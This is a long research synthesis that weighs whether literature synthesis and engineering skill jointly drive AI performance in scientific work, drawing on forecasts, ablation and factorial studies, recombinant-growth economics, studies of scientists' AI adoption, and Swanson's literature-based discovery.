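# Do literature synthesis and engineering skill together drive AI capability in technical work?

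## The claim and how it can be tested

Many forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that it will solve hard technical problems by combining literature synthesis with engineering skill. Literature synthesis means finding, reading and combining results from many publications to reach a conclusion that no single one states. Engineering skill means turning an idea into something that people can run and test, through coding, modelling, simulation, debugging and experimental design. Forecasters mostly take it for granted that a machine that has read an entire scientific literature, and can also write the code and run the experiments to test what it has read, should make discoveries that human specialists miss.

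*II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, contains one of the plainest statements of the claim. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes AI research as a loop of reading the machine-learning literature, thinking of new questions, implementing experiments and interpreting the results. He argues that automated researchers would do this far better than people because they could "read every single ML paper ever written" and "write millions of lines of complex code".

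Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the claim about biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei pictures AI as "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do", including experiments, and suspects that scientists could make hundreds of major discoveries if they were better at "making connections between the vast amount of biological knowledge". Amodei's example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune mechanism. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. In a follow-up essay in January 2026, Amodei argued that AI this powerful could arrive within one to two years (Fortune, 2026).

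In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, emphasises breadth. Kohli points out that almost nobody is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics, whereas AI systems can "ingest and integrate information across fields". Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that companies selling "AI scientists" describe their products in much the same way, as systems that review literature, form hypotheses, conduct experiments and analyse data.

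These forecasts all depend on more than the two abilities. Aschenbrenner also assumes that millions of AI copies will work at many times human speed, and Amodei assumes that AI can control laboratory robots. Any of the forecasts could come true because of these other factors, even if the assumption about reading and building is wrong.

### What "together" could mean

The weakest version of the claim, and the easiest to support, is that successful systems have both abilities. Most of the relevant systems are agents, which are language models that work in steps and use tools such as search, a code runner or a proof checker. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, an agent that comes up with research ideas, writes code, runs experiments and writes the paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a machine-learning workshop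 that accepts 70 percent of submissions. A later agent from Google did much better. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that it beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 research problems, with an average relative gain of 25.2 percent.

These are real achievements, but they could have come almost entirely from one of the two abilities. Both comparisons test a complete system against people, and neither tests it against a version of itself without literature synthesis or without engineering skill. The software that coordinates the agents might also matter. Ha (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, reports tests suggesting that reliable autonomy depends partly on this software, in addition to the underlying model's ability.

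A much stronger version of the claim is that a system needs both abilities, so removing either one would make it fail. If even one system solved a hard problem without access to the relevant literature, that would refute this version for problems of that kind.

An intermediate claim is that each ability makes the other more valuable. Reading or building might achieve something alone, but a skilled engineer gets more out of the literature than an unskilled one. The interaction is the gain from having both abilities beyond the sum of the gains from each alone. Forecasters have most reason to care about this claim because, if it holds, progress in one ability makes progress in the other more valuable. Theories of how inventors recombine old ideas give some reason to expect that it does.

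### The two-by-two test

Measuring an interaction takes four versions of the same system on the same tasks. Write f(L,E) for the score, where L is 1 if the system has the literature and 0 if it does not, and E is 1 or 0 in the same way for engineering skill. The interaction is then

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

Take some invented scores:

| | Without engineering | With engineering |
|---|---|---|
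| Without literature | 10 | 30 |
| With literature | 20 | 60 |

Literature alone adds 10 points and engineering alone adds 20. If the gains were additive, the system with both would score 40. It scores 60, so the interaction is 60 − 20 − 30 + 10 = +20. If neither ability helped without the other, the other three cells would all be 10, and the interaction would be +50.

Published studies seldom fill all four cells. The usual experiment is an ablation, which removes one part of a system and measures what changes. For example, *A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling* (2026) describes agents that rebuilt a published model of how the body absorbs the drug atenolol. When the experimenters cut off retrieval of the source paper, the rebuilt model predicted a peak drug concentration of 30.92 micrograms per millilitre, against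 a reference value of 25.0, an error of 23.7 percent.

That is good evidence that the paper mattered to that system, but it cannot reveal an interaction. In the invented table, removing literature from the full system lowers the score by 30 points, and removing engineering lowers it by 40. These losses total 70, although the two abilities together added only 50. The extra 20 is the interaction, which each ablation counts in full. Calculating it requires the score of the system with neither ability, which is 10, but an experimenter who removes one part at a time never runs that system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an ablation result holds only for the configuration in which the part was removed. If retrieval helps only when a summariser condenses what it returns, removing retrieval measures its benefit with the summariser present, not without one.

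The remedy is a factorial design, which switches several parts on and off in combination. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* to study four aids for an agent that sets up simulations of underground rock and fluid: document retrieval, a memory sheet, and two ways of checking the output. To save computing, they ran a balanced set of eight of the sixteen possible combinations, plus a few extra versions. The eight runs separate each aid's average effect from the pairwise interactions, but they can't separate each pairwise interaction from one of the others. Measuring interactions takes a lot of computing, which is one reason so few people have done it.

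### Why the scale matters

The +20 interaction depends on counting in points. In ratios, literature synthesis doubles the score with or without engineering skill (10 to 20, 30 to 60), and engineering skill triples it with or without literature synthesis (10 to 30, 20 to 60). The same four scores therefore show no interaction when compared as ratios, which can be checked by multiplying along the diagonals (10 × 60 and 20 × 30 both equal 600).

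The right scale depends on what the score measures and what it will be used to predict. If the score counts solved problems, points are natural because each one is an extra problem solved. A ratio scale fits better for forecasts of faster science, which usually come in multiples, such as Amodei's guess that AI could raise the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold.

The choice of units can even change the sign of the interaction. Aschenbrenner argues, in part, that wide reading would help automated researchers pick the right experiments and that careful engineering would stop them wasting runs on bugs. Suppose each ability halves the computing power needed per result, and the two together cut it to a quarter. Results per unit of computing power are then 1 with neither ability, 2 with either alone and 4 with both, an interaction of +1. The computing power saved, out of 100 units,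 is 0 with neither, 50 with either alone and 75 with both, an interaction of −25. In ratios there is no interaction. A report that two abilities are "synergistic" therefore means little without the units.

The result to look for is that literature adds nothing to a system that cannot build but adds something to a system that can. The interaction is then positive on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order, so the finding doesn't depend on the choice of units.

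In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild published AI tools for biology. Each agent had training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper, but no internet access. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's. For ProteinMPNN, a tool that designs amino-acid sequences to fit a given protein backbone, the model Qwen3.8-2.4T averaged 67.9 with the abstract and 76.7 with the full text, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 101.0 and 109.5.

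If the two models stand for a weaker and a stronger engineer, this is a two-by-two design. The full paper raised the weaker model's score by 8.8 points and the stronger model's by 8.5, for an interaction of −0.3. This does not rule out an interaction, because each average comes from three runs and the scores vary widely. Qwen's runs with the abstract, for example, ranged from 52.9 to 78.6. The standard error of the interaction is about 9 points, as large as the effect of the paper itself. The test of literature synthesis is also narrow, since reading one full paper is very different from synthesizing many.

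Other tasks in the same benchmark show how ceilings and floors in scoring can hide the benefit of reading a paper. On a molecule-design task, every model averaged between 99.2 and 101.6 percent with or without the paper, so the paper had no room to improve scores. On a protein-backbone task with a sharp pass mark, the model Kimi K3 scored zero in all six attempts, so any partial benefit from reading would not have shown up. Ho and colleagues' easier tasks also had a ceiling. The unaided agent scored 0.910 out of 1 on them and the best version 0.921, compared with 0.720 and 0.789 on the harder tasks. Ceilings tend to lower a measured interaction, because either ability alone brings scores close to the maximum. Floors can raise it, by making an ability look useless on its own when the test is too coarse to detect its effect.

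### Literature held in the weights

The row marked "without literature" presents the worst difficulty. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, including scientific papers, and the models retain much of it in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that has no search tool to look up documents can still recall what it retained from training.

If recall alone supplied four-fifths of the benefit of the literature in the invented table, the cells labelled "without literature" would be 18 instead of 10 and 54 instead of 30. The interaction would then come out as 60 − 20 − 54 + 18 = +4, when the true figure is +20. Literature would also appear to add only 6 points to a system that can build, when it adds 30.

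Muthupandiyan and colleagues looked for signs of recall in their own experiment. An AI judge searched the transcripts of 72 attempts for implementation details that the agents had not been given. It flagged 24 attempts, seven of them as clear cases. Seventeen of the 24 involved ProteinMPNN, which dates from 2022 and has been widely copied. The researchers also measured how much of each agent's code matched the original in long exact stretches. The highest average was 6.3 percent, for Claude Opus 5 when it had only the abstract. So the strongest engineer in the two-by-two above was probably drawing on memory as well as the abstract, which would make the full paper appear less valuable to it. The researchers could not determine how much of the score came from memory.

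One way to address this is to test models on work published after their training data end. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) did so with a task in which agents had to infer a study's research question from its anonymised code and data. Performance differed only modestly between papers from before and after the cut-off. This gives some reassurance about leakage, where the answer to a test is already in the training data or in what the model can search. Testing on newer papers does much less to rule out the influence of background knowledge, because even a paper published last month builds on decades of earlier work that the model was trained on.

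*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a more drastic test: make a model forget a known result and everything that leads to it, then see whether it can derive the result again from basic axioms and tools. An evaluator (a program, proof checker or laboratory test that scores proposed solutions) would judge the attempt. In principle, the model in the "without literature" row would then truly lack the relevant literature. But this requires a reliable way to make models forget, and unlearning methods still have long-standing problems. The model might succeed only because it kept some memory of the material, or fail because unlearning damaged its reasoning as well as its knowledge.

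Until someone solves that, an experiment that takes away search measures only what literature adds to what the model already remembers, so a small effect is weak evidence that literature does not matter.

### Rival explanations

Even a clear interaction between literature synthesis and engineering skill on a benchmark would not settle what produced the best-known results, because other factors change along with those two. The main alternative explanation is massive search, in which a system generates huge numbers of candidate solutions and keeps whichever ones an evaluator scores highest. This can be done with little reading and fairly routine code. Kohli describes many of the hardest scientific problems as "search and reasoning problems" at their core.

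General reasoning is another possible explanation. A single broad ability could improve both reading and building, so both would rise in stronger models even if combining them added nothing. The comparison between Qwen and Claude can't rule this out, because swapping one model for another changes all of the system's abilities at once.

Computing power and experiments may determine the speed of progress instead. Aschenbrenner writes that limited computing power for experiments is probably the most important bottleneck on automated AI research, and Amodei lists data and the slowness of the physical world among the main constraints in biology.

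Finally, people choose the problems. Kohli's team looks for "root node" bottlenecks, whose solution would open up many other problems. Protein folding, the team's most famous success, had a clear numerical goal and decades of experimental data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest AI breakthroughs in science cluster in fields that already had strong data infrastructure, as one would expect if the choice of problem deserves a good part of the credit.

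## Theories of recombination and the record of human research

Long before anyone made an AI scientist, economists had a theory of why reading and building might matter together. It starts from the observation that inventors mostly combine things that already exist. Thomas Edison, for example, tried thousands of materials for the filament of a light bulb while keeping its other parts much the same. Once the bulb worked, other inventors could use it as a part in desk lamps and headlights.

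In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a model of economic growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones. He compared research to a plant-breeding station that crosses old varieties to get new ones. With n ideas there are n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so the number of candidates grows much faster than the number of ideas.

### More ideas than anyone can develop

An essay on long-run innovation, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of pairs are good, researchers who test all of them gain 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these yield about 60 more ideas. Growth stays modest for a few rounds and then accelerates sharply, reaching 1.6 million untested pairs by round five and 153 million by round six.

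Now suppose that each test costs $1 million. The United States produced about $21 trillion in 2020, so it could test 21 million pairs a year if it did nothing else. Through round five, the country can afford to test every pair, and the supply of ideas limits progress. In round six it can test only about one pair in seven, so more ideas would only add to the pairs waiting to be tested. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

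Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate Weitzman's model with a chance of success that depends on how much researchers spend on each pair. If H is the number of new pairs and R is the research budget, each pair gets R/H. When H is enormous, each pair gets very little, and its chance of success is roughly proportional to the spending, or cR/H for some constant c. Multiplying that chance by H gives cR useful new ideas, so the number of useful ideas doubles when the budget doubles but doesn't change with the number of pairs.

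The theory therefore predicts that engineering becomes scarce once reading is cheap. Suppose a team spends $1 million on each pair, half on reading enough to propose it and half on building and testing it. If AI makes the reading free, the team can test twice as many pairs on the same budget, but any further savings have to come from building and testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, an essay on AI agents in science, likewise describes validation as the new bottleneck.

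Applying this argument to engineering skill has two problems. Weitzman's scarce input is everything that development requires, including laboratory time and materials, and a better engineer can't make cells grow faster. The argument also leaves out that reading can help researchers rule out candidates as well as find them. If a team that knows the literature picks pairs with a 2 percent chance of working instead of 1 percent, it gets twice as many useful ideas from the same number of tests, the same gain as halving the price of a test.

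Growth can depend on how easy this screening is, as in a 2021 model by the economist Charles Jones that *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* also describes. In one version, the quality of combinations follows a bell curve, so each improvement on the best one makes the next harder to find. Once the best is five standard deviations above average, researchers have to consider more than three million combinations, on average, to find a better one. Growth nevertheless stays steady, because sorting through combinations takes no resources in the model and researchers develop only the promising ones. If sorting took resources too, growth would slow down.

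### Choosing what to combine

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, describe two ways AI can aid the search for new combinations. It can help researchers find existing knowledge, as a search engine for scientific papers does. It can also predict which combinations are worth trying, as a program that screens potential drug molecules does.

In their model, a researcher with access to K ideas can form 2^K combinations, because each idea is either in a combination or out of it. Ten ideas give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million. The number of discoveries is proportional to

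((2^K)^θ − 1) / θ,

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how well researchers can find the valuable combinations among all the others. Agrawal and colleagues show that access and θ reinforce each other. Here are some invented values, with the constant of proportionality set to 1:

| | Weaker choosing (θ = 0.1) | Better choosing (θ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Access to 10 ideas | 10 | 15 |
| Access to 20 ideas | 30 | 75 |

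Choosing better adds 5 discoveries for the researcher with 10 ideas and 45 for the researcher with 20, an interaction of +40. The interaction is also positive in ratios, since choosing better multiplies discoveries by 1.5 in the top row and 2.5 in the bottom row.

This model is the clearest theoretical case for an interaction, but its two abilities, access to knowledge and choosing, do not quite match literature synthesis and engineering skill. Access is clearly part of literature synthesis, but choosing could belong to either. A chemist might pick a promising compound by comparing published results, which is literature synthesis, or by running a simulation, which depends on somebody's engineering. The model therefore supports the forecasters' claim only where choosing requires building something. Otherwise, it supports a claim that two parts of literature synthesis interact.

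Agrawal and colleagues also assume that θ falls towards zero as knowledge grows, because no predictor can keep up with the number of combinations forever. Just 266 ideas give about 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Under this assumption, better choices of combinations speed up growth only temporarily, while better access to knowledge raises the growth rate permanently.

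That is close to the opposite of Weitzman's conclusion. The conclusions differ because Weitzman's researchers have to pay to develop each combination, whereas the 2019 model has no separate charge for testing one. So the prediction that engineering becomes the scarce input depends on testing being expensive, and the cost of testing varies a great deal between fields such as software and medicine.

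In both models, AI can help because human access to knowledge is limited. Agrawal and colleagues assume that each researcher's share of all knowledge shrinks as the total grows. For instance, a researcher who can master the square root of the total would know 10 ideas out of 100 (10%), but only 100 out of 10,000 (1%).

The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008) that each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything new. He calls this the burden of knowledge. People respond by studying longer and specialising more narrowly, which leaves each of them less able to innovate alone and more dependent on a team. In a 2005 version of the paper, Jones tested six predictions of this theory on data about individual inventors and found evidence consistent with all six.

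The burden of knowledge is the best reason to expect a lot from a machine that reads everything. If specialists miss useful combinations because nobody has time to learn two fields, a system that knows both should find some of them. But the theory gives little indication of how many of those combinations would work.

### When every step has to work

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) studies production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the result. The name comes from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the simplest version, the chance of overall success is the success rates of all the tasks multiplied together.

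Suppose a research project succeeds only if the team finds a sound idea and then builds it properly, and that better reading raises the chance of finding a sound idea from 40 to 60 percent. Overall success then rises from 4 to 6 percent for a team that builds properly 10 percent of the time, and from 36 to 54 percent for a team that does so 90 percent of the time. Better reading adds 2 percentage points for the weak builders and 18 for the strong ones, and the 16-point difference is the positive interaction between reading and building.

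Better reading multiplies both teams' success by 1.5, so there is no interaction in ratios. The O-ring model is therefore a reason to expect people who both read and build well to solve many more problems, but not to expect them to gain proportionally more from reading than others do.

The effect is bigger in long projects. If a project has ten steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time, the project succeeds 35 percent of the time. Raising one step to 99 percent increases the project's success rate to only 38 percent, but raising all ten increases it to 90 percent. Gradual improvement across many skills can therefore look like a sudden jump in finished work.

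Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, applies the same multiplication to research, treating it as the product of four stages: choosing questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. Oettl writes that AI has transformed the design stage of drug discovery by screening billions of molecules, which has moved the bottleneck to clinical trials that take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug.

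Bottlenecks arise because some factors reach a limit beyond which they can't improve, and because stages take time one after another. If design takes two years and trials take ten, instant design cuts the project from twelve years to ten, and no later advance in design can shorten it further. Multiplication alone doesn't produce a bottleneck, since doubling any of the four factors doubles the product however small the others are.

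Kremer's model also assumes that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker, according to the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory*. This may not hold for AI, because many copies of a mediocre agent might replace a good one if an evaluator can easily identify a successful attempt. A team with a 4 percent chance of success per attempt has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Raising its chance per attempt to 6 percent through better reading adds less than 2 percentage points. Better reading adds almost nothing for the strong builders, who start at 36 percent per attempt, so the interaction becomes slightly negative.

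Real attempts are rarely independent, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Still, the calculation suggests that the O-ring model should suit clinical trials, where each attempt is very expensive. It should suit software much less well because, as Oettl points out, AI can go through nearly all the stages thousands of times without doing anything in the physical world.

### Unusual combinations and outsiders

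In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues reported the best-known test of recombination in actual science. They analysed 17.9 million research papers from all scientific fields, using each paper's reference list as a record of the knowledge it combined. For every pair of references, they measured how much more or less often that kind of pairing occurred in the literature than expected by chance.

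Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2017) report in *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* that most science is very conventional. In more than half of papers from the 1980s and 1990s, the typical pairing was over 64 standard deviations more common than expected by chance. The typical pairing was rarer than chance in fewer than 4 percent of papers, but in 41 percent, at least about a tenth of the pairings were.

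Uzzi and colleagues found that papers combining an exceptionally conventional base with a few unusual pairings were twice as likely to be highly cited. Teams were 37.7 percent more likely than solo authors to add novel combinations to familiar work, which fits the idea that specialists need each other to span fields.

These results favour a careful version of the recombination theory. An AI system that produced strange pairings in bulk would imitate only the rarer half of what highly cited authors do, without the deep grounding in an established field that goes with it. But citation counts measure attention, not whether an idea works. The sample also leaves out combinations that failed before anyone wrote them up, so it can't show how often unusual combinations succeed. Better scientists may write this kind of paper and also attract more citations for other reasons.

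Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, come closer to measuring whether ideas work. They studied 166 scientific problems that large companies had posted for outsiders to solve. The contests drew more than 12,000 scientists. Judges reviewed the entries without knowing who had sent them, so an outsider's lack of reputation couldn't count against a good solution.

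Jeppesen and Lakhani found that the further a scientist's own field was from the field of the problem, the more likely the scientist was to submit a winning solution. An earlier working paper on broadcast contests by Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007) helps to explain why. Solvers relied mainly on existing solutions, and the winners solved problems at the edge of their expertise or outside it. Laboratory studies of analogy examine the same kind of borrowing.

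This is good evidence that a solution from one field can be valuable in another, but weaker evidence that outsiders are better at research in general. Most of the companies had already tried the problems in their own laboratories, so the contests contained problems that the insiders' usual methods had failed to solve. The scientists also chose which problems to attempt, and an outsider had little reason to enter without a promising idea.

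The contests also resemble massive search, described earlier as a rival explanation for AI's successes. With an average of more than 70 scientists per problem, a company needed only one who happened to know the right trick, plus a reliable way to recognise it. Nobody had to read widely, because the company got its breadth by asking many people who each knew something different. An AI developer could do much the same by running many varied attempts.

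### What happened when scientists adopted AI

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues found that science that uses AI covers less ground. It ought to cover more if AI helps researchers combine distant ideas. The team used a language model to search 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025 for AI-assisted work, and it identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent.

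Individual scientists appeared to benefit greatly from AI. Those who used it published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders after an expected 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for those who did not.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63 percent smaller for AI-assisted papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted work were also 22 percent less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many scientists were drawing on the same popular results without building on each other's work.

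The narrowing is small, and some of it may come from the method, because AI-assisted papers share a technical vocabulary that could pull them closer together in a space built from titles and abstracts. But the pattern appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. The follow-on work from a single AI-assisted paper was 3.46 percent broader than usual, so individual AI papers were not leading to narrower research, and the crowding came from where scientists chose to use AI.

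Hao and colleagues found that a topic's funding priority and original impact made little difference to that choice. The availability of data seemed to matter much more. This fits the argument of Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, that the returns to AI tools differ between fields such as biology, which is rich in data, and physics, where anomalies are sparse. Scientists who follow those returns will crowd into topics with plenty of data.

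So the study is evidence against the hope that AI will automatically broaden science, but only weak evidence against the recombination theory. The most common methods in the sample include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which scientists use to find patterns in data, not to synthesize the literature. These methods make one kind of analysis easier, which gives scientists a reason to do more of it. A tool that connected distant publications could have a different effect.

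Hao and colleagues' preliminary analysis of the period since large language models arrived found patterns consistent with the earlier ones, which makes it harder to dismiss the study as being about old tools. Scientists can use these models to read the literature, but many may use them mainly to write or to analyse data they already have, and the study does not separate those uses from literature synthesis.

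AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, seems to have broadened research in at least one area. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that did. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the second, which shifted attention towards neglected proteins. This comparison is more informative about cause and effect, because AlphaFold supplied much more new information about the first group than the second.

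Hill and Stein have so far found no matching shift in early-stage drug development. Weitzman's theory predicts such a gap, since a predicted structure is a new idea that is easy to produce, but developing a drug is expensive. Alternatively, drug companies may just need more time to respond.

There is also some evidence that tools help people more when they already have the skill to use them. Oettl reports a preliminary study of the social sciences and humanities after the 2018 release of BERT, an early language model. In subfields that already had a larger share of AI experts, that share grew more than it did elsewhere. It remains unclear whether those subfields also made more discoveries.

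### What people lack and what machines lack

The people in all of these studies chose their own topics, collaborators and tools. Hao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing scientists with similar early careers. The advantages of using AI persisted, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner, and well-equipped laboratories may find it easier both to use AI and to publish.

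Even if experiments on human scientists perfectly measured the value of bringing in an outsider, that value would be a poor guide to how much a language model gains from reading more. An outsider can win a contest because the insiders never had time to learn the outsider's field, and a language model trained on both fields doesn't have that gap. The model may instead be limited by too few experiments, or by poor judgement about which of many plausible connections to test.

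The human records also lack a separate measure of engineering skill. The reference lists that Uzzi and colleagues studied don't show who could write good code or design a sound experiment, and the contest data record the distance between fields but not the ability to build. Without that measure, researchers cannot use these records to fill in the two-by-two test.

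## Discovery from published literature alone, tested on the past

Literature-based discovery means inferring a new hypothesis by linking published findings that nobody had connected. It comes closer to isolating literature synthesis than the records of human research do, because the person or program proposing the hypothesis only has to read. Other people do the building and testing, often years later.

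Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, started the field in 1986 with the idea of undiscovered public knowledge. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes this as published knowledge that goes unnoticed because its parts belong to fields whose researchers are unaware of one another. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, lists several forms, including a hidden refutation of a hypothesis and a conclusion that nobody has drawn from two published premises.

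Swanson looked for conclusions that no one had yet drawn from published papers. If some papers report that A affects B, and others report that B affects C, then A may affect C, even if no paper mentions A and C together. This is the A-B-C model, and most later work in the field builds on it.

### Fish oil and magnesium

Swanson's first example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson noticed from the titles of papers on the condition that patients tended to have unusually thick blood and platelets that clumped easily. Papers on fish oil reported that one of its fatty acids reduces both problems. Fish oil was A, the blood changes were B and Raynaud's was C. Swanson drew on 25 articles about the effects of fish oil and 34 about how similar changes might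 help Raynaud's patients. No article belonged to both groups, and nobody had cited articles from the two groups together.

The first clinical trial came two years later, from doctors working independently of Swanson. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and timed how long cold took to stop the blood flow in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, the doctors could no longer trigger an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's accompanied another illness did not benefit.

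Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, treated an early report of this trial as support for the method. The trial does support it, but only weakly. If fish oil did nothing, the chance of a result as lopsided as five of eleven against one of nine would be 5 percent according to the trial report, but about 16 percent by Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers. The trial also gives little reason to think that medicine needed Swanson's reading, because the doctors already had a reason to try fish oil, which was that its fatty acids help blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood. More than twenty years after Swanson's paper, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009), a review, found only three randomised trials of essential fatty acids for the condition.

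In 1988 Swanson linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect connections. Doctors have since tested whether magnesium prevents migraine, with mixed results. Peikert and colleagues (1996), in *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium*, gave 81 patients magnesium or a placebo for twelve weeks. By the end, the frequency of attacks had fallen by 41.6 percent with magnesium and 15.8 percent with the placebo. Pfaffenrath and colleagues (1996), in *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine*, tested a slightly lower dose of a different magnesium salt. They stopped their trial early because magnesium was doing no better than the placebo, with ten patients responding in each group of about 35.

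The disagreement has lasted. *Magnesium and Migraine* (Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues, 2025) found eight reviews of the evidence, three of which reported no clear benefit. The evidence is stronger for treating an attack already under way, with favourable results in ten of twelve trials of intravenous magnesium. About forty years on, both of the field's most famous predictions look at least partly right, but neither is settled.

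It is also doubtful that Swanson's discoveries came from reading alone. The essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* points out that he had Raynaud's syndrome and frequent migraines, so he had a personal reason to pick those two conditions out of thousands. A program that has to choose its own topics faces a far bigger search. The writer Michael Nielsen, quoted in *The promise of connected science*, adds that a few earlier papers had tentatively suggested the link between magnesium and migraines, though most scientists ignored them. Swanson's contribution in that case was to assemble convincing evidence, which is still literature synthesis.

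### Automating the search

Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025), in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery*, distinguish two versions of the task. In closed discovery, someone already suspects that A and C are related, and the program looks for B terms that would explain why. In open discovery, the program gets only a starting term and has to find the other terms.

Arrowsmith, an early program that Swanson built with Neil Smalheiser, has a tool for each version. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues describe the tool for the closed version in an essay for the OECD. The user runs two searches of PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, and the program lists words that appear in titles from both searches.

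Counting shared words is simple and works on any amount of text, but it ignores what the text says about them. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025) gives the example of "X affects Y" and "X doesn't affect Y", which a program that only counts shared words would treat as the same.

Counting words also loses the direction of an effect, on which the inference depends. Fish oil should help Raynaud's patients because their blood is too thick and fish oil thins it. Kastrin and colleagues reverse both links in their summary of the case, associating Raynaud's with thin blood and fish oil with thick blood. The two mistakes cancel out, so fish oil still looks like a treatment. If they had reversed only one link, fish oil would look harmful, but a program that counts words would produce the same result.

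Later programs therefore extract relations with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "fish oil TREATS Raynaud's disease". SemRep, a widely used tool for biomedical text, does this with hand-written rules. *A Hybrid Approach to Literature-Based Discovery* (Preiss, 2025) cites a test in which SemRep found 34 percent of the relations it should have, and 55 percent of the relations it extracted were correct.

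The A-B-C model needs two relations at once. If errors are independent, both are correct 30 percent of the time (0.55 × 0.55), and SemRep finds both 12 percent of the time (0.34 × 0.34). Repetition helps when many papers state the same relation, but a connection that nobody has noticed may well depend on relations that few papers state.

A knowledge graph joins these relations into a network, with a node for each term and a line for each relation. Researchers can then look for discoveries by predicting which missing lines should exist, for example by favouring pairs of nodes that share many neighbours. Hetionet, a graph that combines 29 biomedical databases, has 47,031 nodes and about 2.25 million lines. Its nodes form 1.1 billion possible pairs, so nearly all pairs have no line between them, and nearly all of those are correctly left unconnected.

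Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts, so they don't need explicit relations. Language models can write out a full hypothesis, including its conditions, whereas the older methods could only pair one term with another. However, Preiss notes that when researchers have asked language models directly for undiscovered connections, the answers have tended to be shallow and close to well-established knowledge. Kastrin and colleagues describe one response, a system called SciMON that compares each idea with published work and revises it until it is different enough. Its developers report that it produced more original ideas than GPT-4, though original ideas can still be wrong.

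### More connections than anyone can test

If each term has published links to 100 others, there are 10,000 two-step paths from a single starting term and 100 million from 10,000 starting terms. Many of these paths end in the same place, or at something that everyone knows, but there are still far too many left to test. In one search that Preiss cites, researchers found 2,740,314 paths between 35 compounds from the plant *Xanthium* and three types of diabetes, an average of about 26,000 for each pair of compound and disease.

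In Preiss's figures, the problem worsens as a literature grows. With SemRep's relations, 1,472 articles on Raynaud's syndrome or fish oil gave 99 candidate links from a drug or gene to a disease. For Alzheimer's disease and the drug indomethacin, 36,096 articles gave 151,241 candidates. The second literature was about 25 times bigger and produced about 1,500 times as many candidates. Preiss had already removed very common terms, such as "patient", and every pairing of the wrong type before counting.

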